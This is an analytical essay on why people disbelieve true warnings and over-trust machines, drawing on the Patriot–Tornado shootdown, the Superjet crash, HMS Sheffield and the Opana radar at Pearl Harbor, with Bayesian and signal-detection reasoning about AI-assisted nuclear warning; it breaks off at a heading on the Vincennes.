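# Disbelief of True Warnings, the Opposite Failure to Automation Bias

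## Believing false warnings and dismissing true ones

Disbelief of a true warning means judging a report of a real danger to be false, or the danger too unlikely to act on. It is the opposite failure to automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Disbelief is an old theme in the history of surprise attacks, while the idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with computers. Both subjects bear on what a leader would do with a warning of nuclear attack that came partly from artificial intelligence (AI).

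An American crew in Kuwait believed a false warning on the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war. They were operating a Patriot battery, a radar and launcher for shooting down missiles and aircraft, when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They queried the object with the electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, got no reply, and fired. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, and both men aboard died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide, and Patriot training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

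Nine years later, the captain of a passenger jet dismissed a true warning. On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet, a new Russian airliner on a demonstration flight from Jakarta, came out of a circling turn without its pilots noticing and headed for Mount Salak, which was in cloud. The terrain warning system, which compares the projected flight path with a stored map of the ground, sounded "Terrain ahead, pull up" and then, six times, "Avoid terrain". Ten seconds after the first alert, the captain switched the system off. He said, "May be ... data base". The aircraft hit the mountain 38 seconds after the first alert, and all 45 people aboard died. According to simulator tests in the Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), the crew could have avoided the mountain by acting within 24 seconds of the first alert, so the captain had about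 14 seconds left when he switched the system off.

The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, so credulity does not explain their mistake well. The inquiry also blamed many other factors, including overly broad criteria in the computer for what counted as a missile and a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment that its own crew did not know about. The Superjet captain had been the lead test pilot when the manufacturer certified the warning system he dismissed, which makes a dislike of machines an unlikely reason. He lacked a good chart of the terrain. *Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013) recounts that a couple of minutes earlier, while the aircraft faced the flat country towards the sea, he had shown the terrain display to a guest in the cockpit and remarked that terrain was no problem at that moment, and the guest had agreed that it was flat.

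Two questions sort such cases: whether the danger was real, and whether the person believed the warning.

| | Person believes the warning | Person does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **True warning** (the danger is real) | Justified belief | Disbelief (the Superjet captain) |
| **False alarm** (there is no such danger) | Misplaced belief (the Patriot crew) | Correct dismissal |

The cells classify outcomes, which are a poor guide to how well someone reasoned. A person who believes a source that is right ninety-nine times in a hundred will sometimes hold a misplaced belief without having done anything foolish. The record also overrepresents disbelief of true warnings, because it can lead to accidents that are officially investigated. Nobody holds an inquiry when an operator rightly ignores a spurious radar contact, so correct dismissals mostly go unrecorded.

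### Automation bias, algorithm aversion, misuse and disuse

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term automation bias in 1996 for the mental shortcut of following a machine's cue instead of looking for information and thinking it through. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of AI in national security, defines it as relying on an AI aid more than the algorithm's reliability justifies. A pilot who follows an excellent computer without checking shows automation bias under the first definition but not the second.

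Horowitz and Kahn's version is useful because it includes the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, which they define as the tendency to discard an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for relying on the algorithm. The condition about evidence matters because it is sensible to ignore a bad algorithm.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong directive without checking it or despite contradictory readings from other instruments. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. Skitka gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate, and gave half of them a monitoring aid that sometimes stayed silent or issued a wrong instruction. The aided students missed more of the events that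 the aid failed to announce than students without an aid did (an average of 2.44 out of six, against 0.18), and they obeyed most of the wrong instructions. They still did better over the whole task. They also underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. People can rely on a machine even when they have a low opinion of it, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask whether people trust AI.

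An error of commission belongs in the table under misplaced belief, but an error of omission doesn't belong in the table at all, because there was no warning to believe. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let her drift off course for 24 hours until she ran aground. The cause in such a case is too much trust in the machine, but from outside it looks just like disbelief, because a danger arrives and nobody responds. An unanswered attack is therefore not in itself evidence that anyone distrusted anything.

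Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, has an older pair of terms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. Designers set an alarm's sensitivity by trading false alarms against missed dangers, often without considering the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs. If the danger is rare, a sensitive alarm will usually be wrong when it sounds, and its users will learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers impose without regard to its effect on the people who must work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

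Disuse is broader than disbelief. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, a case that involved no warning. Disbelief concerns a single message, which may come from a person or a machine. The Superjet captain certainly disbelieved a true warning, but it is doubtful that he had algorithm aversion, since he had spent more than twenty hours in the air testing the system and seems to have doubted one entry in its map.

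In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) measured misuse and disuse by asking participants to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of a fallible detector. They defined misuse as the probability that a participant erred when the detector was wrong, and disuse as the probability that a participant erred when it was right. These measures are slightly broader than the two error cells of the table because they also include cases where the detector reported that nobody was there. Participants tended to over-rely on the detector when they saw its verdict before deciding and to under-rely on it when they saw the verdict only afterwards, so the two opposite failures do not require different kinds of people.

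### Undetected, disbelieved, or not acted on

Accounts of surprise often do not distinguish between three failures that need different remedies. All three occurred in the loss of the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield*, which Argentine aircraft hit with an Exocet anti-ship missile on 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, killing 20 of her crew.

Interference from a radio transmission kept *Sheffield*'s own radar from detecting the aircraft. Sandboxx, a military news site, attributes the transmission to a nearby vessel, while the Royal Naval Association's *4 May* reports that *Sheffield* herself was using a communication system at that moment.

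Other ships did detect it. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, the carrier HMS *Invincible* found a contact about 180 miles away some 13 minutes before the missile struck. The contact was consistent with the Argentine aircraft, but the force had met many spurious contacts over the previous few days and judged this one spurious too. Nothing else at the time pointed to an attack. Seven minutes later *Sheffield*'s sister ship *Glasgow* picked up the approaching aircraft's radar transmissions and alerted everyone, which left *Sheffield* five minutes. This alert was firm, but by Sandboxx's account the officer in charge of *Sheffield*'s air defence, called back to the operations room, did not believe that the ship was within range of Exocets.

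Then the missiles came into view. Several officers on the bridge stood "mesmerized", again according to Sandboxx, and did not sound the alarm to the crew. They probably believed the danger was real but still did not act.

Better sensors help when a danger would otherwise go undetected, but they may not make people more likely to believe a warning. In the Superjet accident, the air traffic controller received no terrain alert because nobody had entered the terrain around Mount Salak into his radar system, so trusting the radar more would not have helped him. When people believe a warning but fail to act on it, the remedies are different, such as drills, prepared orders, or an option that the leader can accept.

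Disbelief and inaction can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a leader thinks an attack is 30 per cent likely and does nothing. One test is whether the leader would have acted if certain the attack was coming. If so, the low estimate prevented the response, and the case is one of disbelief. If not, because every available action looked worse than waiting, more persuasive evidence would have changed nothing. Historians can seldom apply this test cleanly, because archives preserve what leaders did far better than how probable they thought things were.

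### The path of a warning

A warning has to pass through several people before a leader can disbelieve it. A sensor or a human source picks something up. An operator reads the sensor, or an intelligence officer listens to the source, and decides whether there is anything to report. An analyst compares the report with others and judges what it probably means, and an adviser chooses what to tell the leader and how confidently. The leader decides what to do, and other people carry out the order.

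A sensor's designers and managers decide in advance what will count as a warning. Staff at Jakarta had switched off the sound on the controller's radar alerts, so even a working alert would have been only a blinking label on a busy screen. Operators dismiss warnings by attributing them to a fault, weather or friendly aircraft, as happened with the radar report from Opana in Hawaii before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. An analyst can accept every fact in a report and still fit it to the existing estimate of what the enemy intends. An adviser can hold the warning back until it is firmer, or qualify it so heavily that the leader feels permitted to wait. Even if the leader believes the warning, the people who must act on it may not.

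A long chain of people can lose many true warnings even if no one in it is especially sceptical. If an operator, an analyst, an adviser and a leader each accept nine true warnings in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only about 66 per cent of true warnings get past all four. If each also accepts three false alarms in ten, fewer than one false alarm in a hundred gets through. The chain filters out both kinds because every person in it must accept a warning for it to get through. In practice, their mistakes are probably not independent. If all four are convinced that the enemy will not attack, they will tend to dismiss the same warnings, and the later checks add little.

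When time is short, the same people have to carry out several steps. The Patriot battery was working on its own, with part of its communications equipment still in transit from the United States, and its crew had to read the screen, interpret it and decide within a minute. The Superjet captain was operator, analyst and leader at once. A decision-support system, which is software that gives a person an assessment or recommendation but leaves the decision to them, can similarly combine steps if it takes over the operator's reading and the analyst's interpretation. There are then fewer people who might dismiss a true warning or catch a false alarm.

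### From disbelieved people to disbelieved machines

Most of the sources that leaders wrongly disbelieved in the past were spies, diplomats, allied governments, engineers, or soldiers reading an instrument, and very few were algorithms. The Superjet case is one of the closer precedents for disbelieving an algorithm, because the software itself compared the aircraft's path with the ground and warned the crew directly. The comparison is still limited, because a terrain warning system applies fixed rules to a stored map, and a captain's position is very different from a head of government's.

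Some causes of disbelief do not depend on who or what gives the warning. One is a strong prior conviction. The captain thought the ground below was flat, which would have made him less likely to believe a shout from his navigator too, though perhaps not by as much. Other causes are a run of recent false alarms, which the officers off the Falklands experienced, and how much would be lost by acting on a false warning. Where causes like these explain a historical case, it is reasonable to expect something similar with AI.

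Doubts about motive apply less well to software. People often doubt a human source because they doubt what the source wants. A spy may be working for the other side, and an ally may be trying to drag the recipient of the warning into a war. Software has no such aims of its own, which removes one reason for suspicion, although its makers have interests and an enemy may feed it false data. However, a human source can respond to doubt by answering questions, producing a document, or going over a superior's head.

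Researchers have had mixed results applying ideas about trust between people to trust in machines. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Muir based an early theory of trust in automation on studies of trust between humans, and predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly. Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice plant in which one subsystem failed from time to time. Contrary to what the theory suggested, participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after failures. The simulation is weak evidence about how presidents respond to warnings, but it shows that even seemingly obvious ideas about trust between people need testing before anyone applies them to machines.

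For AI, then, researchers have to show that people reject correct machine warnings when the stakes are high and the event is one they have never seen. Horowitz and Kahn read earlier research on algorithm aversion as showing that people grow more cautious about algorithms as stakes rise, which would point towards disbelief. The definitions of automation bias and algorithm aversion also pose a problem, because both assume that somebody knows how reliable the machine is. Skitka knew because she had built her aid to be right 94 per cent of the time. With a system that warns of nuclear attack, engineers can count the false alarms, but they have no real attacks from which to measure its detection rate. They must estimate that rate from tests and simulations, and a leader who seems too trusting on one estimate may seem too sceptical on another.

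## When it is reasonable to doubt a warning

Whether doubting a true warning was a mistake in reasoning depends on what the person knew at the time, including how likely the danger seemed before the warning and how often the source had been right. Whether they should have acted despite their doubt is a separate question, which depends on what they would have lost by acting.

### How much a warning should change a belief

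Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is not, so that a probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of danger before the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning when there is danger divided by its probability when there is none.

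In an invented example, a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900. In calm times, the chance that an attack is under way at any given check is one in a million. After an alert, the odds of an attack are about 0.0099 to 1, a probability of about 1 per cent. The probability is this low because false alarms would far outnumber detected attacks. In 100 million checks there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of some 10,100 alerts would be true.

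Now suppose there is a crisis, and the chance of attack before the alert is 1 per cent. The same alert from the same sensor raises it to about 99 per cent. Two officers who trust the sensor equally could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether there is a crisis. The officer who thinks times are calm and doubts the alert may be badly wrong about the times, but he is giving the sensor the weight its reliability justifies, so he is not showing algorithm aversion.

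If a second sensor of the same quality also gave an alert, it would multiply the odds by 9,900 again and raise the calm-time probability of attack from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. This works only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. If one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, such as a fault in shared software, the second alert multiplies the odds by only about 98, and the probability of attack is about 49 per cent. If one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, the probability is about 9 per cent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) avoids counting the same evidence twice by treating sources that depend on each other as a single source.

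### How probable a danger must be before acting

Suppose a leader must either act or wait, and thinks the probability of danger is p. C_false is the loss from acting when there is no danger, and C_miss is the loss from waiting when the danger is real. Each loss is measured relative to the right choice, so C_miss includes only the damage that acting would have prevented. If a missile will destroy a city whatever the leader does, C_miss does not include the destruction of the city.

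The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Acting is better when the second is larger than the first, which is the case when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It can be very low for a reversible measure that does little harm, such as calling air crews back from leave. If recalling them needlessly does 1 unit of harm and being caught without them does 999, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. The threshold can be much higher for an irreversible measure, such as bombing the other side's airfields first. If no attack was coming, the bombing starts a war, which does 100 units of harm. If an attack was coming and the leader waited, the harm might be only 10 units, because the country could still fight after the first blow. The threshold is then 100 divided by 110, or about 91 per cent.

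The single alert in calm times, with its 1 per cent chance of being true, therefore justifies recalling the crews but not bombing the airfields. The expected loss from recalling them is about 1, against about 10 for leaving them on holiday. The expected loss from bombing is about 99, against about 0.1 for waiting. So it can be foolish not to take precautions against an attack that a leader thinks very unlikely, and right to hold back from bombing even when the leader thinks an attack more likely than not.

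Blum and Paté-Cornell applied this kind of reasoning to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American naval base on Oahu, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. They imagined an analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division who had to judge where Japan's aircraft carriers were going and when to raise the alarm. Using documents of the time, they estimated a 6.2 per cent chance that the carriers' next target was Oahu and a 55 per cent chance that it was Manila Bay, in the Philippines. After diplomacy broke down and reports came in that Japanese task forces were forming, those estimates rose to 9.5 and 86 per cent.

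From 27 November, American listening stations heard nothing from the Japanese carriers. Blum and Paté-Cornell judged this silence four times as likely with the carriers in home waters or on the open ocean as with them near the Mandate Islands, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. But they judged it equally likely in home waters and on the open ocean, so silence alone could not show whether the carriers were still in Japan or on their way to Hawaii. On 6 December, after ten days of silence, their model still gave only a 2.5 per cent chance of an attack on Oahu within a week.

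The model nevertheless produced an alert for Oahu on 2 December. Blum and Paté-Cornell had assigned a loss of 1 to an unannounced attack there and a loss of 0.00001 to an alert, which implies that an alert was justified if the probability of attack exceeded one in 100,000. On these figures, people could reasonably think that Hawaii would probably not be attacked that week, but they should still have prepared for it.

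The figures are open to question. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no document that compared the two costs, and they present their own as illustrative. They also chose the probabilities long afterwards, knowing where the carriers had gone. The Army analysis that supplied their list of Japanese objectives did not mention Hawaii, and they added Oahu because other reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably". Their model assumes that an attack will come sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never entirely false. That was a fair assumption about the Pacific in late 1941. In a country that can expect peace to continue, a threshold of one in 100,000 could produce so many alerts that people stopped responding to them, and the cost of an alert would have to include that loss of credibility.

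### Signal detection theory

In the 1950s Peterson, Birdsall, Swets and others developed signal detection theory, which describes how a receiver, such as a radar set or a person, should decide whether it has picked up a signal or only background noise. Readings tend to be higher when there is a signal, but noise sometimes produces a high reading, and a faint signal can produce a low one. The receiver therefore needs a cut-off above which it reports a signal. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed signals but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The receiver can reduce both errors at once only through better discrimination, meaning less overlap between the readings with a signal and those without one.

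The table continues the sensor example, under the assumption that the readings follow bell curves of equal width with and without an attack. The last column gives the probability of an attack after one alert in calm times.

| Sensor and cut-off | Attacks missed | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensor, high cut-off | 1 in 10 | about 1 in a million | about 950,000 | about 49% |
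| Original sensor, as above | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | about 1% |
| Original sensor, low cut-off | 1 in 1,000 | about 16 in 10,000 | about 640 | about 0.06% |
| Better sensor | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | about 22,000 | about 2% |

With the low cut-off, the sensor misses almost nothing, but an alert in calm times no longer justifies even recalling the crews, because the chance that it is true is 0.06 per cent, below the 0.1 per cent threshold for recall. The disuse of automation that Parasuraman and Riley traced to false alarms can therefore be reasonable.

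A person who dismisses a true warning may be bad at telling true warnings from false ones, or may be good at it but demand strong evidence because false alarms do harm. Training might help someone who cannot tell the difference, but it won't change the mind of someone who thinks a needless mobilisation is worse than a late one. A single dismissed warning does not show which explanation is correct, so one needs to know how the person responded to many warnings, including false ones.

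Intelligence analysts rarely have such a record. Blum and Paté-Cornell preferred to have the analyst judge each report as it arrives and update the odds by Bayes' rule, because the original mathematics of signal detection requires knowing in advance how signals and noise are distributed. According to Blum's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic models for warning of national security crises*, analysts have experimented with Bayesian methods since the late 1960s, but versions that did not allow for a changing situation proved unsuitable for warning.

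### Whether intelligence failures are inevitable

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the American research organisation RAND, used the idea of signals and noise in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) to explain why the attack surprised the United States. She found that several government agencies had each held part of the evidence, but nobody had put it together. Other signals pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, while bureaucracy delayed some of the relevant reports and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that earlier indications of an attack had also come to nothing, which made the United States less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

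These explanations correspond to different parts of Bayes' rule. Noise lowers the likelihood ratio, because a report that would be just as likely if Japan were about to attack Siberia is no evidence of an attack on Hawaii. The planners' belief that Japan would not start a hopeless war lowered the prior odds. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book emphasizes the prior, warning of "a poverty of expectations", meaning a preoccupation with a few familiar dangers. Better intelligence collection can reduce the noise, but it may do little to help a planner who has never seriously considered the target.

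In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that failures of this kind are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent in judging it, and reforms made after a disaster decay. He thought that the major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts overlooking relevant facts. He also argued that reforms such as worst-case analysis were either impractical or created new problems while solving old ones. In signal detection terms, worst-case analysis lowers the cut-off without improving discrimination, so a government that adopts it will miss fewer attacks but have more false alarms.

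Betts repeats a story about a retired official who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues came to him predicting war, every year he denied it, and he said he "was only wrong twice". Those two mistakes were the world wars. He was right in about 96 per cent of years, and if he had nothing else to go on, it was sensible to believe that there would probably be no war in any particular year. But his advice was bad if it discouraged cheap preparations, which a chance of war of about 4 per cent would have been more than enough to justify.

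In a later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts distinguished three obstacles: foreign adversaries, faulty organisation, and the inherent limits of human thought and of intelligence work. In a review of the book in the CIA's journal, Dujmovic (2007) highlights Betts's point that analysts can be wrong for the right reasons.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl argues that preventing an attack depends on intelligence specific enough to act on and policymakers who are receptive to it. He bases this on a comparison of well-known failures and successes, and disputes the usual view that attacks succeed because warnings get lost in noise or officials lack imagination. Bayes' rule helps explain why specific intelligence matters. Rumours of war are common in any tense period, but a false report is unlikely to match the other side's actual units, route and timing. A precise report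 that other evidence supports therefore has a higher likelihood ratio than a general rumour.

Israeli scholars still disagree about whether to treat strategic surprise as almost inevitable. In 2024 Azar Gat claimed that every attempt by a state to achieve strategic surprise in the twentieth century had succeeded. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, replied that governments should try to prevent surprise, mainly by improving intelligence, instead of accepting it.

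Betts and Dahl disagree less than they seem to. Betts claims that no reform will eliminate failures, which is compatible with many of them having been avoidable. But Dahl's remedy needs receptive leaders, and Betts has a strong reason to doubt that governments can arrange for those. A leader who is more receptive to warnings in general will also believe more false ones. Getting leaders to give more weight to good warnings than to poor ones would help, but that is much harder.

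### Hindsight bias

Once people know that an attack happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias makes past doubts look less reasonable. Wohlstetter noticed the bias in judgements of Pearl Harbor and remarked that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that her book strongly influenced his research, including its account of how the bias led people to blame Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander at Pearl Harbor, for missing signals buried in noise.

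*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account had four possible outcomes. One group of students estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what happened. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so most of them received false information.

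In all 24 comparisons, students who believed that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had not been told the outcome. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who did not know the result of the war put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. Fischhoff calculated that learning of an outcome had about the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of two, and that the effect was larger for less likely outcomes. This larger effect matters for surprise attacks, which usually seem unlikely beforehand.

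The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won found this highly relevant, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won found it fairly irrelevant. Knowing what happened may similarly make the one correct report in a thick file seem more important to a historian.

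Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly reduced its effect on their answers. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, the average effect fell only from 10.8 to 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered, the effect was 8.7 points. An inquiry faces the same difficulty when it tries to put itself in a leader's position.

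Other researchers have had mixed results in repeating the work. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect among 890 participants, while Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not reproduce it. Hindsight bias probably exists, but Fischhoff's 24 results out of 24 may exaggerate how reliably it appears. What people wrote before an attack is still better evidence of how probable they thought it was than what they remembered afterwards. In another study, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, the participants overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

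### The choice of cases

Historians could correct perfectly for hindsight and still get a misleading picture, because the famous cases are disasters. A government might receive 1,000 warnings of attack over many years, of which 50 are true. It cannot tell which are true, so it gives each a 5 per cent chance, and it dismisses them all because the only available response is expensive. Its beliefs are perfectly calibrated, meaning that it trusts the warnings to the degree that they are usually right. A historian who studies the 50 attacks will find a dismissed warning before every one, and may conclude that the government could not recognise a real threat. The evidence in the government's defence is the 950 correct dismissals, most of which went unrecorded.

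Cynthia Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that the public associates warning with failures like Pearl Harbor, while successes attract little notice. A correct warning may even be recorded as a false alarm. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because surprise is lost, the prediction turns out to be false and the analysts lose credibility. Gat's claim that strategic surprise always succeeded has the same problem, since a plan that a government abandoned when its target mobilised might never count as an attempt.

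Dahl's comparison of failures with successes reduces this problem but does not remove it. A foiled attack was still a real attack, so the warnings in both groups were true. Comparing them can help explain why leaders believed one true warning and not another, but it cannot show whether leaders who believed more true warnings would also have believed many more false ones. Judging whether a particular leader doubted too much also requires knowing how many similar warnings had already proved false and what the leader could easily have done while still in doubt.

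## Correct sensor data explained away at Opana in 1941 and aboard the Vincennes in 1988

Someone who receives a correct sensor reading still has to decide what caused it, and may do so within minutes, based on what they already expect. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the radar worked well, but an American lieutenant mistook the Japanese aircraft it detected for American bombers. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose radar was also working well, mistook an Iranian airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down.

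### The echo at Opana

The Opana radar, near the northern tip of Oahu, was an SCR-270, a mobile type that reached the island in about July or August 1941. Its crew had learned to use it entirely on the job. Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating it on 7 December, and Lieutenant Kermit Tyler took their report. All three later testified under oath. Tyler gave the earliest account, the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, about two weeks after the attack. The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army* dates from 1944, and the Joint Congressional Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr* comes from its postwar inquiry.

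Lockard remembered working from 4 to 7 a.m. on Sundays and holidays and starting at 7 on weekdays, while Elliott believed the 4 to 7 schedule applied every day. Elliott regarded the work mainly as practice. Lockard was used to seeing echoes from patrols, training flights and the Clipper, a passenger flying boat.

The two men were due to close down at 7 that Sunday, but the truck that would take them to breakfast had not arrived, so they kept the set running to give Elliott some practice. At 7:02 an echo appeared 136 miles to the north. It was so large that Lockard mistook it for the radar's own outgoing pulse and suspected a fault. His doubt was as natural as Tyler's would be, but he could test it by checking the equipment. He found nothing wrong and concluded that the echo came from aircraft, the largest group he had ever seen on the screen.

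Elliott said he then suggested reporting the echo, and Lockard objected that their exercise was over. According to Elliott, he argued that an unscheduled report would make better practice for the people who would have to intercept real aircraft, and Lockard gave way. Nobody answered the direct line to the information centre at Fort Shafter, because the plotters, who marked aircraft on a large map there, had left at 7. Elliott tried another line and reached the switchboard operator, Private Joseph McDonald, who went to look for someone and found Tyler.

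Accounts differ on when the Opana operators telephoned to report the aircraft. The timeline in the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* puts Elliott's call at 7:06, with the aircraft 113 miles away, but they would have had to fly at about 360 miles an hour to get there by then, twice the speed given in the same timeline. At the lower speed, they would have reached that point at about 7:10, which fits Elliott's estimate that seven or eight minutes passed before he telephoned. Lockard, however, remembered calling when they were still 132 miles away. Tyler put his own conversation with the radar station at about 7:20.

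### Tyler's explanation

Tyler was a fighter pilot on his second turn of duty at the centre. Nobody had explained his duties to him, no controller was present to direct fighters, and the centre did not yet have staff to identify aircraft. He had seen other plots on the map since about 6:10 and thought they looked normal.

He also had a reason to expect friendly bombers. While driving to work, he had heard a Honolulu radio station playing Hawaiian music. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a friend in bomber command had told him that the station played such music all night when American bombers were flying in from the mainland, so they could steer by the signal. He inferred that B-17s were coming, and a dozen were in fact on their way. He told the Roberts Commission that he had only suspected this and had no official word. He thought for a moment and told the caller, "Well, don't worry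 about it".

The explanation did not fit perfectly, because the echo came from almost due north and the bombers had set out from California, to the north-east. Tyler told the commission that he thought they were off course and perhaps working out some problem. This added detail made his explanation fit a reading that might otherwise have counted against it.

The size of the formation was the best evidence that these were not the B-17s, because the first Japanese wave had 183 aircraft. Witnesses differ on how much of this Tyler heard. Lockard said that he gave the direction and distance and described the number of aircraft as unusually large. Elliott, who could hear only Lockard's side of the call, remembered him repeating the distance. Accounts even differ, according to the local history site Monmouth Timeline, over whether Lockard or Elliott made the call. Tyler's own testimony is the most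 persuasive, because he said within weeks, and against his own interest, that the operator had told him of "a large number of aircraft". However, neither he nor Lockard mentioned a figure, and Tyler had so little experience of radar that he may not have known how large an echo a dozen bombers would make.

Tyler's belief that the aircraft were friendly was understandable. The radars usually tracked friendly aircraft, he had evidence of a particular friendly flight, and the Army had called off an alert about a week earlier. His decision to do nothing is harder to defend. Even a small chance of an attack would have justified telephoning Major Bergquist, the officer who had assigned him to the centre, on a Sunday morning. Tyler later told the commission that "perhaps I should have done something", though by then he knew that the echo had been the Japanese attack force.

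### What half an hour could have changed

Lockard wanted to switch off the radar after the call, but Elliott persuaded him to continue for practice. They followed the aircraft until about 7:40, when the planes were some 20 miles from the island and reflections from the mountains hid their echo. The attack began at about 7:50.

If Tyler had raised the alarm at 7:20, the Army would have had half an hour, which was not enough to get its fighters ready. The historian Thurston Clarke, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, writes that the fighters were on four hours' notice, so the Army would have needed that long to arm and launch them. Half an hour might have been enough to send gunners to their posts, close watertight doors on the ships and move some aircraft apart. But Tyler would first have had to convince a superior, who would have had to convince the Navy, and each of them might have assumed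 the radar had picked up the B-17s. A warning would probably have saved some lives and ships without preventing the disaster.

The radar track was still valuable after the bombs fell, because it pointed back towards the Japanese carriers. Elliott and Lockard, proud of detecting something so far away, had taken their log of readings back to camp to show it off and had given it to their platoon commander. *At Dawn We Slept*, by Prange, Goldstein and Dillon, criticises the Army for not telling the Navy about the track at any time that day, and says that doing so would have spared the Navy a long search in the wrong places. Disbelief does not explain this part of the failure, because by then nobody could have doubted what the echo was.

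The Army did not discipline Tyler. In 1944 the Navy's court of inquiry found that the radar warning system had been ineffective that morning, partly because it could not distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the joint Congressional committee concluded that the commands in Hawaii had made "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty". A more experienced officer in Tyler's place would also have had no way to identify the aircraft, though he would have known whom to call.

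### The *Ward* and the submarine

The Navy also had a warning that morning. At about 6:45, the destroyer *Ward* shelled and depth-charged a small submarine near the entrance to Pearl Harbor, in waters closed to submerged submarines. Her captain, William Outerbridge, reported this by radio at 6:53. He took care to mention the gunfire because it showed that the crew had seen the submarine, whereas a crew may drop depth charges on a doubtful sound. The report reached the duty officer ashore after 7:10. Senior officers sent another destroyer to investigate and asked for confirmation. Admiral Kimmel, who heard of the report at about 7:40, later testified that there had been false reports of submarines before and that he had wanted to verify this one. The submarine was a Japanese midget, and researchers found its wreck in 2002 with a shell hole in it.

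The Army did not know about the submarine, and the Navy did not know about the radar echo. Each report had an innocent explanation, but the two explanations were unrelated, since a mistaken submarine sighting does not make bombers any more likely to arrive from the mainland. Suppose that either report alone would have raised the odds of an attack by an invented figure of twentyfold. For an officer who had both, the odds should have risen about four-hundredfold. Dismissing each of two warnings on its own can therefore be reasonable even when dismissing them together is wrong.

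### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

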